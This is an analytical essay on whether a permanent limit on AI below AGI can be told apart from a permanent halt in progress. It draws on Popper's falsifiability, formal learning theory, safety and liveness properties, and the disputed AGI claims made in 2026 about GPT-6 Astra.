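# Could a permanent limit on AI below AGI be told apart from a permanent halt?

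## What is the difference between a limit below AGI, a permanent halt, and AGI that stays as it is?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, about as well as they do it. Definitions differ a good deal, but most writing on the future of AI asks when systems will reach some such level. A less common question is whether they ever will. AI might stay below AGI forever. Progress might stop permanently at some level, which could be on either side of AGI. Or systems might reach AGI and then never improve. People use the same words (plateau, stall, limit, wall) for all three possibilities. The three overlap, but one can be true while another is false.

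### Definitions

Frontier capability at time t, written c(t), is the highest level of general ability that any AI system has shown up to that time, so it never falls, even if the best system disappears. The AGI threshold, A, is the level of general ability at which a system meets a stated definition of AGI. Putting general ability on a single scale is a simplification, and people disagree about where A lies, but this is enough to reason about the question.

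- A ceiling below AGI is the outcome in which frontier capability never reaches the AGI threshold, whatever the cause. In the notation, c(t) < A for every t.
- A halt is the outcome in which frontier capability stops rising for good, at any level. There is some time T such that c(t) = c(T) for every t after T.
- AGI then stable is the outcome in which AI reaches the threshold and frontier capability later stops rising for good. There is a T as before, and c(T) ≥ A.

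A limit concerns how capable AI can become, while a halt concerns whether it is still improving. AI will either reach AGI or stay below it, and in either case it will either keep improving or stop permanently, so exactly one of four outcomes will occur.

| | Progress ends | Progress never ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI never reaches AGI | Ceiling and halt together | Ceiling without a halt: c(t) creeps upward for ever below A |
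| AI reaches AGI | AGI then stable | AI passes AGI and goes on improving |

"Ceiling" applies to every cell in the top row, and "halt" applies to every cell in the left column. People who predict that AI will hit a wall usually mean the top left cell, where both words apply, so they don't need to choose between them.

### Two uses of "permanent halt"

The phrase "permanent halt" also has two meanings in current writing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, begins from calls for a "pause or permanent halt to AI development". That is a decision, and his main example is the proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word for something that happens to capability. One of the scenarios it takes from the OECD, the intergovernmental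 economic organisation, has the title "Progress stalls": the rapid gains of recent years halt, and progress plateaus. Diminishing returns from larger training runs could bring this about, or a shortage of computing resources, a fall in investment, or a lack of algorithmic breakthroughs. Nobody has to decide anything. (The scenario runs only to 2030, so it describes a stall that may or may not last.)

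From here on, "halt" means that capability stops rising, and "deliberate stop" means a decision by developers or governments to cease advancing AI. A deliberate stop may not produce a halt. Bostrom warns that a pause could go wrong if work continues underground or in less cooperative states, in which case c(t) may keep rising throughout. He also describes a pause in which hardware and algorithms keep improving, so that capability leaps once the pause ends. On a graph, capability would stay flat and then climb steeply, and the flat stretch would look just like a halt while it lasted.

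### Why every ceiling ends in a halt of noticeable progress

The top right cell of the table is the odd one. How could AI improve for ever and never arrive? Take the curve

c(t) = A(0.9 − 0.5 × 2^(−t))

and let t count decades. Frontier capability starts at 0.4A. After one decade it stands at 0.65A, after two at 0.775A and after three at about 0.84A. Each decade closes half of the remaining distance to 0.9A, and half of it always remains. So c(t) rises at every moment and never passes 0.9A, let alone A. By the definitions this is a ceiling and not a halt, since there is no time T after which c(t) stays the same.

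People living in such a world would hardly describe it that way. After 100 years, all future progress adds up to less than 0.0005A, which no realistic test would detect. It makes more sense to count breakthroughs, meaning rises of at least a fixed, noticeable size. If that size is 0.01A and the rises don't overlap, there is room for at most 50 between 0.4A and 0.9A (strictly 49, because capability never quite reaches 0.9A). On this curve, 25 come in the first decade, 12 in the second and 6 in the third. The last is complete after about 56 years, when c(t) reaches 0.89A, and no breakthrough follows it even though the curve keeps rising.

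The shape of the curve plays no part in the argument. Let d be the smallest rise that counts as a breakthrough. After n breakthroughs, frontier capability has risen by at least n × d. Under a ceiling the total rise is always less than A − c(0), the distance from the starting level to AGI. Hence

n < (A − c(0)) / d

which is a finite number, and so there must be a last breakthrough. Every ceiling therefore ends as a halt in noticeable progress, whether capability creeps towards its limit or gets there in jumps with long gaps between them. The formula limits the number of breakthroughs, however, and not their dates. Fifty breakthroughs a century apart would take five thousand years.

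This argument makes the questionable assumption that a breakthrough has a fixed size on a scale where A is a finite number. If each halving of the distance to 0.9A counts as a breakthrough instead, the same curve yields one every decade forever. Counting this way can be reasonable. Cutting a machine's error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises its accuracy by less than one percentage point, but for some jobs that makes a useless machine useful. Anyone who relies on the argument has to choose what counts as a breakthrough beforehand and keep to it.

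A permanent halt does not imply a limit below AGI, because progress could end below the AGI threshold A, say at 0.7A, or above it, say at 3A. Even if we knew that no breakthrough would ever come again, we would still need to know the level at which progress ended to tell a limit below AGI from AGI that stays as it is. If that level is below A, there is both a limit and a halt, and the only remaining question is whether AI could go no further or people stopped trying.

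### What "de facto" adds

A ceiling below AGI is also called a permanent de facto limit, meaning that no system ever passes that level, whether or not one could have. A proof that AGI is impossible would guarantee a ceiling, but AI could also stay below AGI forever even if AGI were possible, just as a novelist can die without finishing a book that could have been finished.

Bostrom gives two examples of how such a limit could form without anyone intending it. A short moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or governments keep extending a pause without ever formally making it permanent. Each extension is temporary, but c(t) stays below A as long as the extensions hold. Accidents and public anger could have a similar effect. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of what might follow AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that large accidents or credible near misses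 could make major further steps politically, legally or commercially infeasible even if they remain technically achievable. They are discussing the steps from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than large organisations of people, but their reasoning could also apply to steps below AGI.

### Bostrom's plateau

These categories predate the current debate and first applied to technology in general. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) catalogues ways humanity's future could go wrong. Its "crunches" are futures in which people survive but never reach what Bostrom calls a posthuman level, a condition radically different from the present one. In one, "technological arrest", the transition proves so difficult that "we never get there". In another, a world government or some other static social equilibrium stops technological progress. Both have the same outcome and differ only in cause.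 Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than sudden disasters, but added that a substantial slowdown in technological and economic development would be a reason to look at them more closely.

Some years later, in *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom first drew two trajectories for technological capability. In one, it stays close to its current level. In the other, it rises well above that level and then levels off permanently, still short of the posthuman condition. If we replace the posthuman condition with A, each trajectory is both a ceiling and a halt. Bostrom then considered three possible causes: natural law forbids going further, going further is too difficult, or humanity "decides" not to. He put "decides" in quotation marks because institutions or attitudes might block development as an unintended consequence.

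Bostrom found all of these explanations weak. He argued that many hard but feasible steps would delay a posthuman condition without preventing it. Difficulty could cause a permanent plateau only if nobody could break the problem into steps, as with an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers cannot build by trial and error or from separately tested parts. Such a barrier would also have to block every technology that leads to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI. A ceiling below AGI requires only that AI fall short, however far medicine or materials science advances. This is a weaker claim than Bostrom's plateau, so his doubts about the plateau count somewhat less against it.

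In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom made plateauing one variety of "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. By maturity he meant productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A world that gets AGI and then sees no further improvement might never reach maturity, and it would then count as stagnant even though AI had passed A.

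### Five worlds

The best-known scheme made for AI itself comes from two theoretical computer scientists, Scott Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, a blog post of April 2023. They took the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that correspond to possible answers to the P versus NP problem, the central open question about which computations are feasible. Their own worlds are these:

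- AI-Fizzle: AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon and has a real but disappointing effect, rather as nuclear power did.
- Futurama: AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one and does many expert tasks at a small fraction of the cost, but remains a tool.
- AI-Dystopia: the technology is much the same as in Futurama, and the result is surveillance, job losses and entrenched inequality.
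- Singularia: AI improves itself at an ever-increasing pace and treats humanity with benevolence.
- Paperclipalypse: AI is similarly powerful, and is hostile or indifferent to people, who die out.

AI-Fizzle resembles the ceiling, but it is defined by AI's effect on the world, while c(t) measures ability. This applies both to Aaronson and Barak's version and to the *AI-Fizzle* wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The wiki version is closer to the ceiling, because it covers futures in which transformative AI is never created, so that AI's overall effect stays smaller than that of the industrial or the computer revolution. Still, a fizzle could happen without a ceiling. In one scenario from Aaronson and Barak, the data and computation needed for good performance might grow so fast that people remain cheaper for most jobs. A system could then meet a definition of AGI in the laboratory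 but have little effect outside it. Conversely, Futurama might fall short of AGI. Its AI does many expert tasks, in some fields better than any person, but whether that puts it above or below A depends on the definition. Futurama also leaves open whether AI keeps improving, so it is not the same as AGI then stable.

A fizzle in Aaronson and Barak's sense also differs from a ceiling because it can end. They point out that their worlds also depend on discoveries, laws and social choices, and that humanity could move from one to another. Impagliazzo's worlds, by contrast, correspond to mathematical conjectures, so whichever one we live in, we have always lived in it.

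The scheme mostly leaves out what causes each outcome. Aaronson and Barak ask whether AI could fizzle "by political fiat" but don't pursue the question. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak* objects that the essay sorts futures by outcome alone and names each group after one supposedly typical member. The objection is fair, and the gap has practical consequences. On the Manifold prediction market *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, one commenter asked whether never getting superintelligence "because we stop trying" would count as AI-Fizzle.

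None of these schemes has a separate category for "AGI then stable". Genewein and colleagues come closer when they ask whether AI progress will soon plateau near human level or continue to superintelligence. They leave the answer open. The pace of the past decade might continue without major blockers until at least the end of this one, or the current approach to AI might reach its limits by then. They also describe a case in which single AI systems stop improving near human level while computing power keeps growing. Developers could then run millions of copies and organise them into teams, firms or markets, which might become far more capable than any of their members. How well this would work, and for which kinds of problem, is an open research question. But if a coordinated group counts as one system, frontier capability would still be rising, so a plateau in the individual models would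 not be a halt.

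## Why can no observation show that AGI will never come?

The claim that AI has a permanent ceiling below AGI covers every future date, but people can only observe dates up to the present. Even after a thousand years below the AGI threshold, AGI could still arrive the next year. This is an old problem in the philosophy of science, and it doesn't affect all claims about the future of AI equally, since events could prove some of them true, others false, and a few neither.

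### Claims that one case can refute

Karl Popper uses the example of swans in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his book on the logic of science. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan disproves it. Popper called this an asymmetry between verifiability and falsifiability. He traced it to the logical form of universal statements, which cover every case of some kind and so never follow from reports of single cases, though one such report can contradict them.

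The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists, which a single observation can prove but not disprove. Seeing one unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out, failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't establish that there are none elsewhere.

"AGI will never come" is like the claim about swans, because it means that every year is a year without AGI. "AGI will come some day" is like the claim about unicorns. The two claims about AGI contradict each other, so anything that confirms one refutes the other.

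Popper proposed that a claim belongs to empirical science only if experience could refute it. By that test, the claim that AI has a permanent ceiling below AGI is scientific, while "AGI will come some day", with no date attached, is not. The test doesn't determine which claim is true.

### What a finite record can show

Suppose a panel reports every year, forever, whether AI made a breakthrough that year and whether frontier capability has reached the AGI threshold. This set-up follows Schulte and Juhl's *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology* (1996), in which physicists report each year whether they have discovered a new elementary particle. At any date, people have only a finite number of reports.

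Here, a finite record can confirm a claim if, when the claim is true, the reports up to some date are certain to prove it. A finite record can refute a claim if, when the claim is false, the reports up to some date are certain to disprove it. These definitions come from formal learning theory, which studies what questions evidence can answer and by what methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) calls the two kinds of claim verifiable and refutable. Since the panel reports only breakthroughs, "halt" means that no further breakthrough comes.

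| Claim | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: AI never reaches AGI | No | Yes, when AGI arrives |
| AI reaches AGI some day | Yes, when AGI arrives | No |
| A halt will come some day | No | No |
| Progress has already halted | No | Yes, at the next breakthrough |
| AGI then stable | No, though it can confirm that AGI has arrived | No |
| No AGI by 2100 | Yes, at the end of 2100 | Yes, if AGI arrives by then |

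"Progress has already halted" has the same form as the ceiling, since it means no future year will bring a breakthrough. "A halt will come some day" is much harder to test, because someone who believes it can respond to any breakthrough by saying a later one will be the last. Schulte and Juhl make the same point about the claim that there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle, which isn't refuted by a new discovery or confirmed by a long period without one.

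"AGI then stable" has this problem too. Before AGI arrives, it may still arrive, and while AI keeps improving afterwards, it may still stop.

Only "no AGI by 2100" has a yes in both columns, because it has a date. Schulte and Juhl describe a theorem that makes this connection exact. If each report can take only finitely many forms, and a question is bound to get a conclusive answer eventually, whatever happens, then there is one date by which the answer will have come in every possible future. The possible records form a tree that branches every year, and each branch can be cut where the answer becomes certain. If every branch ends, the whole tree is finite, and its longest branch gives the deadline. "Will AI ever reach AGI?" has no such deadline, because the branch on which AGI never comes goes on without end. Forecasters can add a date, but this changes the question.

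The table also assumes that the arrival of AGI would enter the record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses ravens instead of swans, notes that some non-black ravens might stay hidden for ever. "All ravens are black" would then fit every observation and still be false. Similarly, if a laboratory built an AGI and never disclosed it, the public record would still look as though AI had a ceiling below AGI.

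The definition of AGI has to stay fixed as well. Popper admitted that people can always escape a refutation, for instance by changing a definition to avoid it, but said scientific method should exclude such moves. If people who believe in a ceiling raise the AGI threshold every time a system reaches it, nothing can refute their claim.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists draw a similar distinction when they describe what a program should do. Some programs, such as those that control networks, have no natural end, so a requirement may concern infinitely many steps. In 1977 Leslie Lamport divided such requirements into safety and liveness properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave liveness a formal definition.

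A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, such as two processes entering a critical section of code at the same time. If a run of the program violates the property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, such as the program finishing its task. By definition, no finite part of a run can rule the good thing out.

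A ceiling below AGI is a safety property in which the "bad thing" is the arrival of AGI, and "AI reaches AGI some day" is a liveness property. ("Safety" is a technical term here and implies nothing about whether AGI would be dangerous.)

Some liveness properties can never be confirmed, so the two terms do not match the columns of the table exactly. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is starvation freedom, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often. The good thing is an endless series of events, so no finite run contains all of it. "AI progress never ends" has the same form. Its opposite, "a halt will come some day", is also a liveness property, since any record could continue with nothing but quiet years. No record can therefore rule out either claim.

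Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property, although one of the two may be trivial. The prediction that AGI will come, but not before 2100, has both parts. The safety part is that no AGI comes before 2100, and an AGI in 2060 would refute it. The liveness part is that AGI comes eventually. If 2100 passes without AGI, only this part remains open, and no observation can refute it. "AGI then stable" is a liveness property with no safety part to test. Whatever the reports have contained so far, later ones could still record AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, and then endless quiet.

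Watching AI progress is like watching a program whose code one can't read. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) uses such a program as an example: if it is going to finish, the observer will eventually see it finish, but if it will run for ever, no observation will establish that. A programmer who can read the code may be able to prove that the program will never finish, by showing that it always satisfies some condition that prevents it from finishing. For AI, such a proof would have to come from theory, because the record of past progress can't supply it.

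### Settling on the truth without knowing it

Certainty may be too much to ask for. Kevin Kelly and other learning theorists also study a weaker standard, called deciding a question "in the limit". A method meets it if, whatever happens, the method eventually gives the right answer and never changes it again. Nobody has to know when this has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

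To judge whether there is a ceiling, it works to answer "ceiling" every year until AGI appears and "no ceiling" from then on. This simple method is right from the first year if AI never reaches AGI, and otherwise it is wrong only until AGI appears, so its answer changes at most once. A more cautious method, which answers only when the evidence proves the answer, does worse by this standard because it would never answer if there were a ceiling.

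An old criticism of this standard is that it allows any behaviour in the short run. Someone could answer "AGI will come" until the year 3000, switch to "ceiling" if it hasn't come by then, and still end up with the truth. Learning theorists respond by also counting changes of mind. This person may have to change twice, to "ceiling" in 3000 and back if AGI appears in 3001, and the first change would then have replaced a true answer with a false one. Of the methods that settle on the truth, those that never need more than one change give the answer "ceiling" or "no opinion yet" for as long as AGI hasn't appeared.

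This argument is not a forecast. Someone using the method would answer "ceiling" on the day before AGI arrived, even if every expert could see it coming. Counting changes of mind doesn't account for how likely each outcome is, so someone who puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 90 per cent can accept the whole argument. How far a long period without AGI should lower that probability is a separate problem.

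The natural method for detecting a halt is to answer "halted" after every quiet year, meaning a year without a breakthrough, and only then. If a halt does come, the answer is right from the first quiet year after the last breakthrough onward. If breakthroughs never end, the method returns to "halted" after every quiet year, is wrong each time, and never settles as long as quiet years keep occurring. Genin and Kelly call a method a limiting verifier of a claim if it converges to belief in the claim exactly when the claim is true. This method is a limiting verifier of "a halt will come some day", so it guarantees the right final answer only if progress ends.

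No cleverer method can remove this weakness. Schulte and Juhl show why with an imaginary demon that controls the discovery of particles, and their argument also applies to AI. Suppose a method is used each year to predict, from the annual reports, either "a halt will come" or "progress never ends". The demon grants a breakthrough every year while the prediction is "a halt will come" and withholds breakthroughs while it is "progress never ends". If the prediction settles on "a halt will come", breakthroughs continue for ever. If it settles on "progress never ends", there are no more breakthroughs. Otherwise, it never settles. Every method therefore fails in at least one possible future.

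The demon needs room for an unlimited number of breakthroughs, and the room below AGI is limited. With the earlier figures, a start at 0.4A and breakthroughs of 0.01A, fewer than 60 fit below the AGI threshold. Each can make the natural method switch to "not halted" and back, so in a world with a ceiling it switches at most 118 times before it settles. The demon can only keep the method switching forever by letting AI pass the AGI threshold. Even so, observers below the threshold could never tell whether they had seen the last switch, because the next breakthrough might be centuries away.

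The demon's argument concerns guarantees, and real progress may be much easier to interpret than the demon's. How much we can infer from the record depends heavily on background assumptions. Suppose we knew that, as long as progress continues, consecutive breakthroughs are never more than 20 years apart. Then 21 years without a breakthrough would prove that progress had halted, and if capability was below A at that point, they would also prove a ceiling. But this assumption is a claim about every future gap, so the record can refute it but cannot confirm it, and anyone who relies on it needs some other reason to believe it. Popper raised this objection against any general principle meant to justify reasoning from past cases to future ones, because experience could support the principle only with the help of a further principle, and so on without end.

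### One event, and the word "permanent"

Only the arrival of AGI can distinguish a ceiling from "AGI then stable". Until then, every possible record fits both. A century without a breakthrough at 0.9A could be the start of a permanent limit or a long pause before AGI arrives and progress ends at some higher level. Once AGI arrives, a ceiling is permanently ruled out, and the remaining question is whether AI will keep improving.

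A ceiling below AGI can be told apart from a permanent halt at the present level only if capability rises. Suppose capability has stood at 0.9A since 2040 and rises to 0.91A in 2501. The rise refutes the claim that progress stopped for good in 2040, but there could still be a ceiling. No observation could refute the ceiling without also refuting the halt, because a permanent halt at 0.9A would guarantee a ceiling.

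Suppose frontier capability has stood still since 2040, at 0.9A in one world and at 3A in another. In 2500, people in each world can tell which side of the AGI threshold they are on, but after 460 years without progress, neither group can exclude a breakthrough in 2501. Having already reached AGI therefore makes it no easier to show that progress has ended permanently.

People who believe in a ceiling below AGI will learn they are wrong if AGI arrives, but people who believe that AI will reach AGI and eventually stop advancing may never learn they are wrong, because each new breakthrough leaves open a later stop. If they made the bolder claim that the arrival of AGI will be the last breakthrough, any later breakthrough would refute it. But the bolder claim is also false if AI never reaches AGI, and no finite record will ever show that. Schulte and Juhl describe claims of this type, which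 new evidence could refute at any time but which may be false without ever being refuted.

### If the future is finite

This argument might seem to depend on annual reports continuing forever, which is unrealistic. Humanity will presumably end at some point, and "AI never reaches AGI" would then mean only that AI doesn't reach AGI before humanity ends, which is a claim about a limited number of years.

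*Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (2015), an article on the philosopher's terminology, supports the objection by distinguishing strictly universal statements, which cover an unlimited range of cases, from numerically universal ones, which cover a limited set and are strictly speaking singular statements. "No AGI before the end" would be numerically universal, because it is short for "no AGI in 2027, none in 2028, and so on to the last year". People could check the claim for each year as that year passed. The ceiling would then seem to belong with "no AGI by 2100", with a yes in both columns.

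This is logically correct, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether AGI will ever come. People in 2101 can look back and confirm that no AGI arrived by 2100, but once the last year is over, nobody is left to confirm that AGI never arrived. The claim would still have been true. Alpern and Schneider treat a program run that finishes as an infinite run that repeats its last state forever. The same convention suits frontier capability, which by definition never falls. If everything that could build AI disappears while capability stands at 0.9A, c(t) stays at 0.9A, and there is both a ceiling and a halt.

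The last people alive might come close to knowing that AGI will never come. If they could predict the date of the end, they could say in the final week that AGI was almost certainly not going to arrive. Without a known date, people in any given year couldn't rule out that AGI would arrive later. The end would also have to include everything else capable of building AGI, since machines below the AGI threshold might outlive humanity and continue the research.

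If the question is whether AGI will arrive by a set date, even a very distant one, someone can still be there to answer it. But "no AGI by 3000" could be true even if AGI arrives in 3001.

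## Who decides whether the plateau lies below AGI?

People on a permanent plateau could tell which side of the AGI threshold they were on only if they agreed where it was, and they might well not. In September 2026 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that AGI had arrived, and one of the field's best-known critics rejected the claim the same day. Both were talking about the same model and could see the same test results. If AI never improved again, people would have to resolve that disagreement to know whether AI had stopped short of AGI or had reached it and stayed there.

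### One plateau, two outcomes

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for judging whether a plateau lies below AGI. It defines AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult. Following a leading theory of human intelligence, it divides general ability into ten categories: general knowledge, mathematics, reading and writing, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, hearing, speed, and three kinds of memory (working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval). Each category is worth up to 10 points, and a total "AGI Score" of 100 means AGI.

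GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their project page, so the newest models have no official score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still relies on the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

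Suppose the best AI test score reaches 90 in 2030 and stays there forever. If the threshold for AGI is 95, there is a ceiling below AGI. If it is 85, AI reached AGI by 2030 and then stopped improving. The systems, test results and dates are the same in both cases.

| Final AGI Score | Threshold 85 | Threshold 95 | Threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ceiling | Ceiling | Ceiling |
| 90 | AGI then stable | Ceiling | Ceiling |
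| 97 | AGI then stable | AGI then stable | Ceiling |

All nine cells contain a halt, because the definition of a halt doesn't mention the threshold.

People already use different thresholds for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues set it at 100 on the score they invented, while a market on the forecasting site Manifold counts anything above 95, so a plateau at 97 would be AGI by the market's threshold but not by theirs. One argument for the lower threshold is that, by the inventors' own account, 100 describes someone who has mastered everything in the tests, which a college degree does not guarantee.

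The choice of threshold can greatly change a forecast even when the forecaster's beliefs about AI stay the same. A forecaster might think there is a 10 per cent chance that progress ends below 85, a 20 per cent chance that it ends between 85 and 95, and a 70 per cent chance that AI gets further. Their probability of a ceiling is then 10 per cent if the threshold is 85 and 30 per cent if it is 95.

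The AGI Score also stops at 100, so a system that reaches 100 cannot score higher, however much it improves. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether AI had levelled off at AGI or kept improving beyond it.

### Equal scores, unequal systems

A system could reach 90 by scoring 9 in every category, or by scoring 10 in nine of them and 0 in long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the second system would have a kind of "amnesia" that its total score doesn't show, and they recommend publishing the category scores too. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone could call a system generally intelligent if it retained nothing between sessions.

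Whether a system counts as AGI depends partly on how its category scores are combined. The AGI Score is their ordinary average, but *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes another method. The effect of changing the method can be seen with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The even system, with 90 in every category, still gets 90, but the one without memory, with 100 in nine categories and 0 in memory storage, gets 0. Raising its memory storage score to 10 would lift its geometric mean to 79 and its ordinary average from 90 to 91. If the threshold is 85, it would then be AGI by the ordinary average but not by the geometric mean, so whoever chooses the average also decides whether this system is AGI.

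### Four kinds of threshold

A test battery such as Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score is a list of tasks that people must grade, and they accept that graders may arrive at different totals. The Manifold market *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* counts AGI as released once outside customers can use a system "with an AGI Score eventually judged to be above 95%". The score must come from Hendrycks and colleagues, or from a third party using comparable methods, within six months of the model's release.

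If a company's announcement decides whether AGI has been reached, no one has to grade the system. *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a contract on the wallet app Solflare, pays out if any company "officially announces that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" before 2031. The terms "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. But companies may have commercial reasons for announcing AGI or not, so two with identical systems could fall on opposite sides of this threshold. Until April 2026, a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, the payments now run through 2030 whatever happens to the technology.

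OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by occupational performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AGI Score leaves out the specialised know-how that many jobs require, so a system could score 100 and still fall short of the charter's standard. A system could also meet that standard and later fall short of it without getting any worse. If machines take over most of today's valuable work and it becomes cheap, people will move to work that machines can't do, and that work may come to make up most of the economic value.

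The last option is to rely on expert judgement. ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs tests for AI, defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It does not treat a full score on its latest test as proof of AGI.

### The claims of 2026

That test, ARC-AGI-3, requires an AI agent to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the environments. *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, from Push to Talk, reports that in the spring of 2026 no model from the biggest laboratories had reached 1 per cent. On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which received two different scores on the test, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

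The difference comes from the harness, the software that runs a model during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter harness is closer to how a person plays, remembering what they have just tried. If the threshold for AGI were 90 per cent, the same model on the same day would have scored below it with one harness and above it with the other. Frontier capability is measured by the best result, so the higher score should count, provided that a model and its harness form one system.

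Even the higher score depends on the settings. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6 per cent, and that two Stanford researchers suspected OpenAI of rerunning its tests to get the best figures. ARC Prize's results include both numbers, 98.6 at the model's maximum reasoning effort and 99.9 at a lower one, so in this case OpenAI may only have switched from one genuine result to another.

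Going by ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI had made a leap with Astra. But Goldstuck notes in *AI is now superior to humans* that the model scored 61 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor. So although moving the threshold can't create or remove a halt, changing the test can.

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The ARC Prize test has fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life.

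Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more willing to use the term AGI. In the spring he said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World, and described AGI as AI that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though still unevenly. At Astra's launch he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Brockman did not tie his percentage to any test, so nobody can check whether the remaining 20 to 30 points were gained over the summer.

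Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said twice that AGI had been achieved. In the spring he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it had, but he meant an agent that could make a billion-dollar app that is briefly popular and then "kind of dies away". He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". It had already arrived by his spring definition, so he was either using a stricter one or repeating his earlier claim. He also had a financial interest in the claim, since Astra had been trained on Nvidia's chips.

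The same day, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised the field for decades and co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had given neither a definition nor enough evidence. Marcus and Miles Brundage had earlier drawn up ten criteria for AGI, and Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI*. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) similarly criticises both executives, neither of whom had named a definition, test or threshold in September.

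The argument continued in November. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, and asked whether it was "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that can be done on a computer. He answered "almost", because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Late that month Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, as Inc. Russia reported, so he evidently thought it had not arrived yet.

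If capability had stopped rising at the end of November 2026, the four kinds of threshold would have given these answers:

| Threshold | Answer | What could change it with no new progress |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Score above 95 | Ceiling, going by the last official score of 57 | Someone grades a newer model above 95 |
| Company's announcement | Ceiling, since neither Brockman's remark nor Huang's post was a company's official claim to have achieved AGI | A company makes the claim |
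| OpenAI's charter | Probably a ceiling, since nobody has shown that AI outperforms people at most valuable work | Better evidence, or a change in which work is valuable |
| Judgement of experts | Yes for Huang and Brockman, "almost" for Mollick, no for Marcus | A different choice of experts |

The AGI Score gives the firmest of these answers because one of its categories is long-term memory storage, and a system with none can't score more than 90, however good it is at everything else. If the newest models still have none, they score below 95 no matter who grades them.

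### Moving the threshold

People who think AGI is close often complain that sceptics move the threshold whenever AI approaches it. The history of the ARC-AGI tests seems to fit this complaint. François Chollet of ARC Prize said that scores on the first version took four years to rise from 0 to 5 per cent (quoted in Willison 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. Two harder versions followed. Now that Astra has beaten the third version, ARC Prize is working out what the next one should test.

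Taken to the extreme, this would create a ceiling by definition, resulting from how people use the word "AGI". If people always set the threshold 10 points above the best system, on a scale without a top, then c(t) < A at every date, however capable AI becomes. Machines could surpass everyone alive in every field and still be "below AGI".

The usual reply is that the definition has stayed the same and the early tests were poor proxies. On this view, each success showed that a system can pass a test without having the ability it was meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues give reasons to take this seriously. Models make up for their lack of long-term memory by keeping enormous amounts of text in their context window, and for unreliable recall by searching the internet. These workarounds can earn high scores without fixing the weaknesses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also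 describes growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks, which progress is overtaking anyway.

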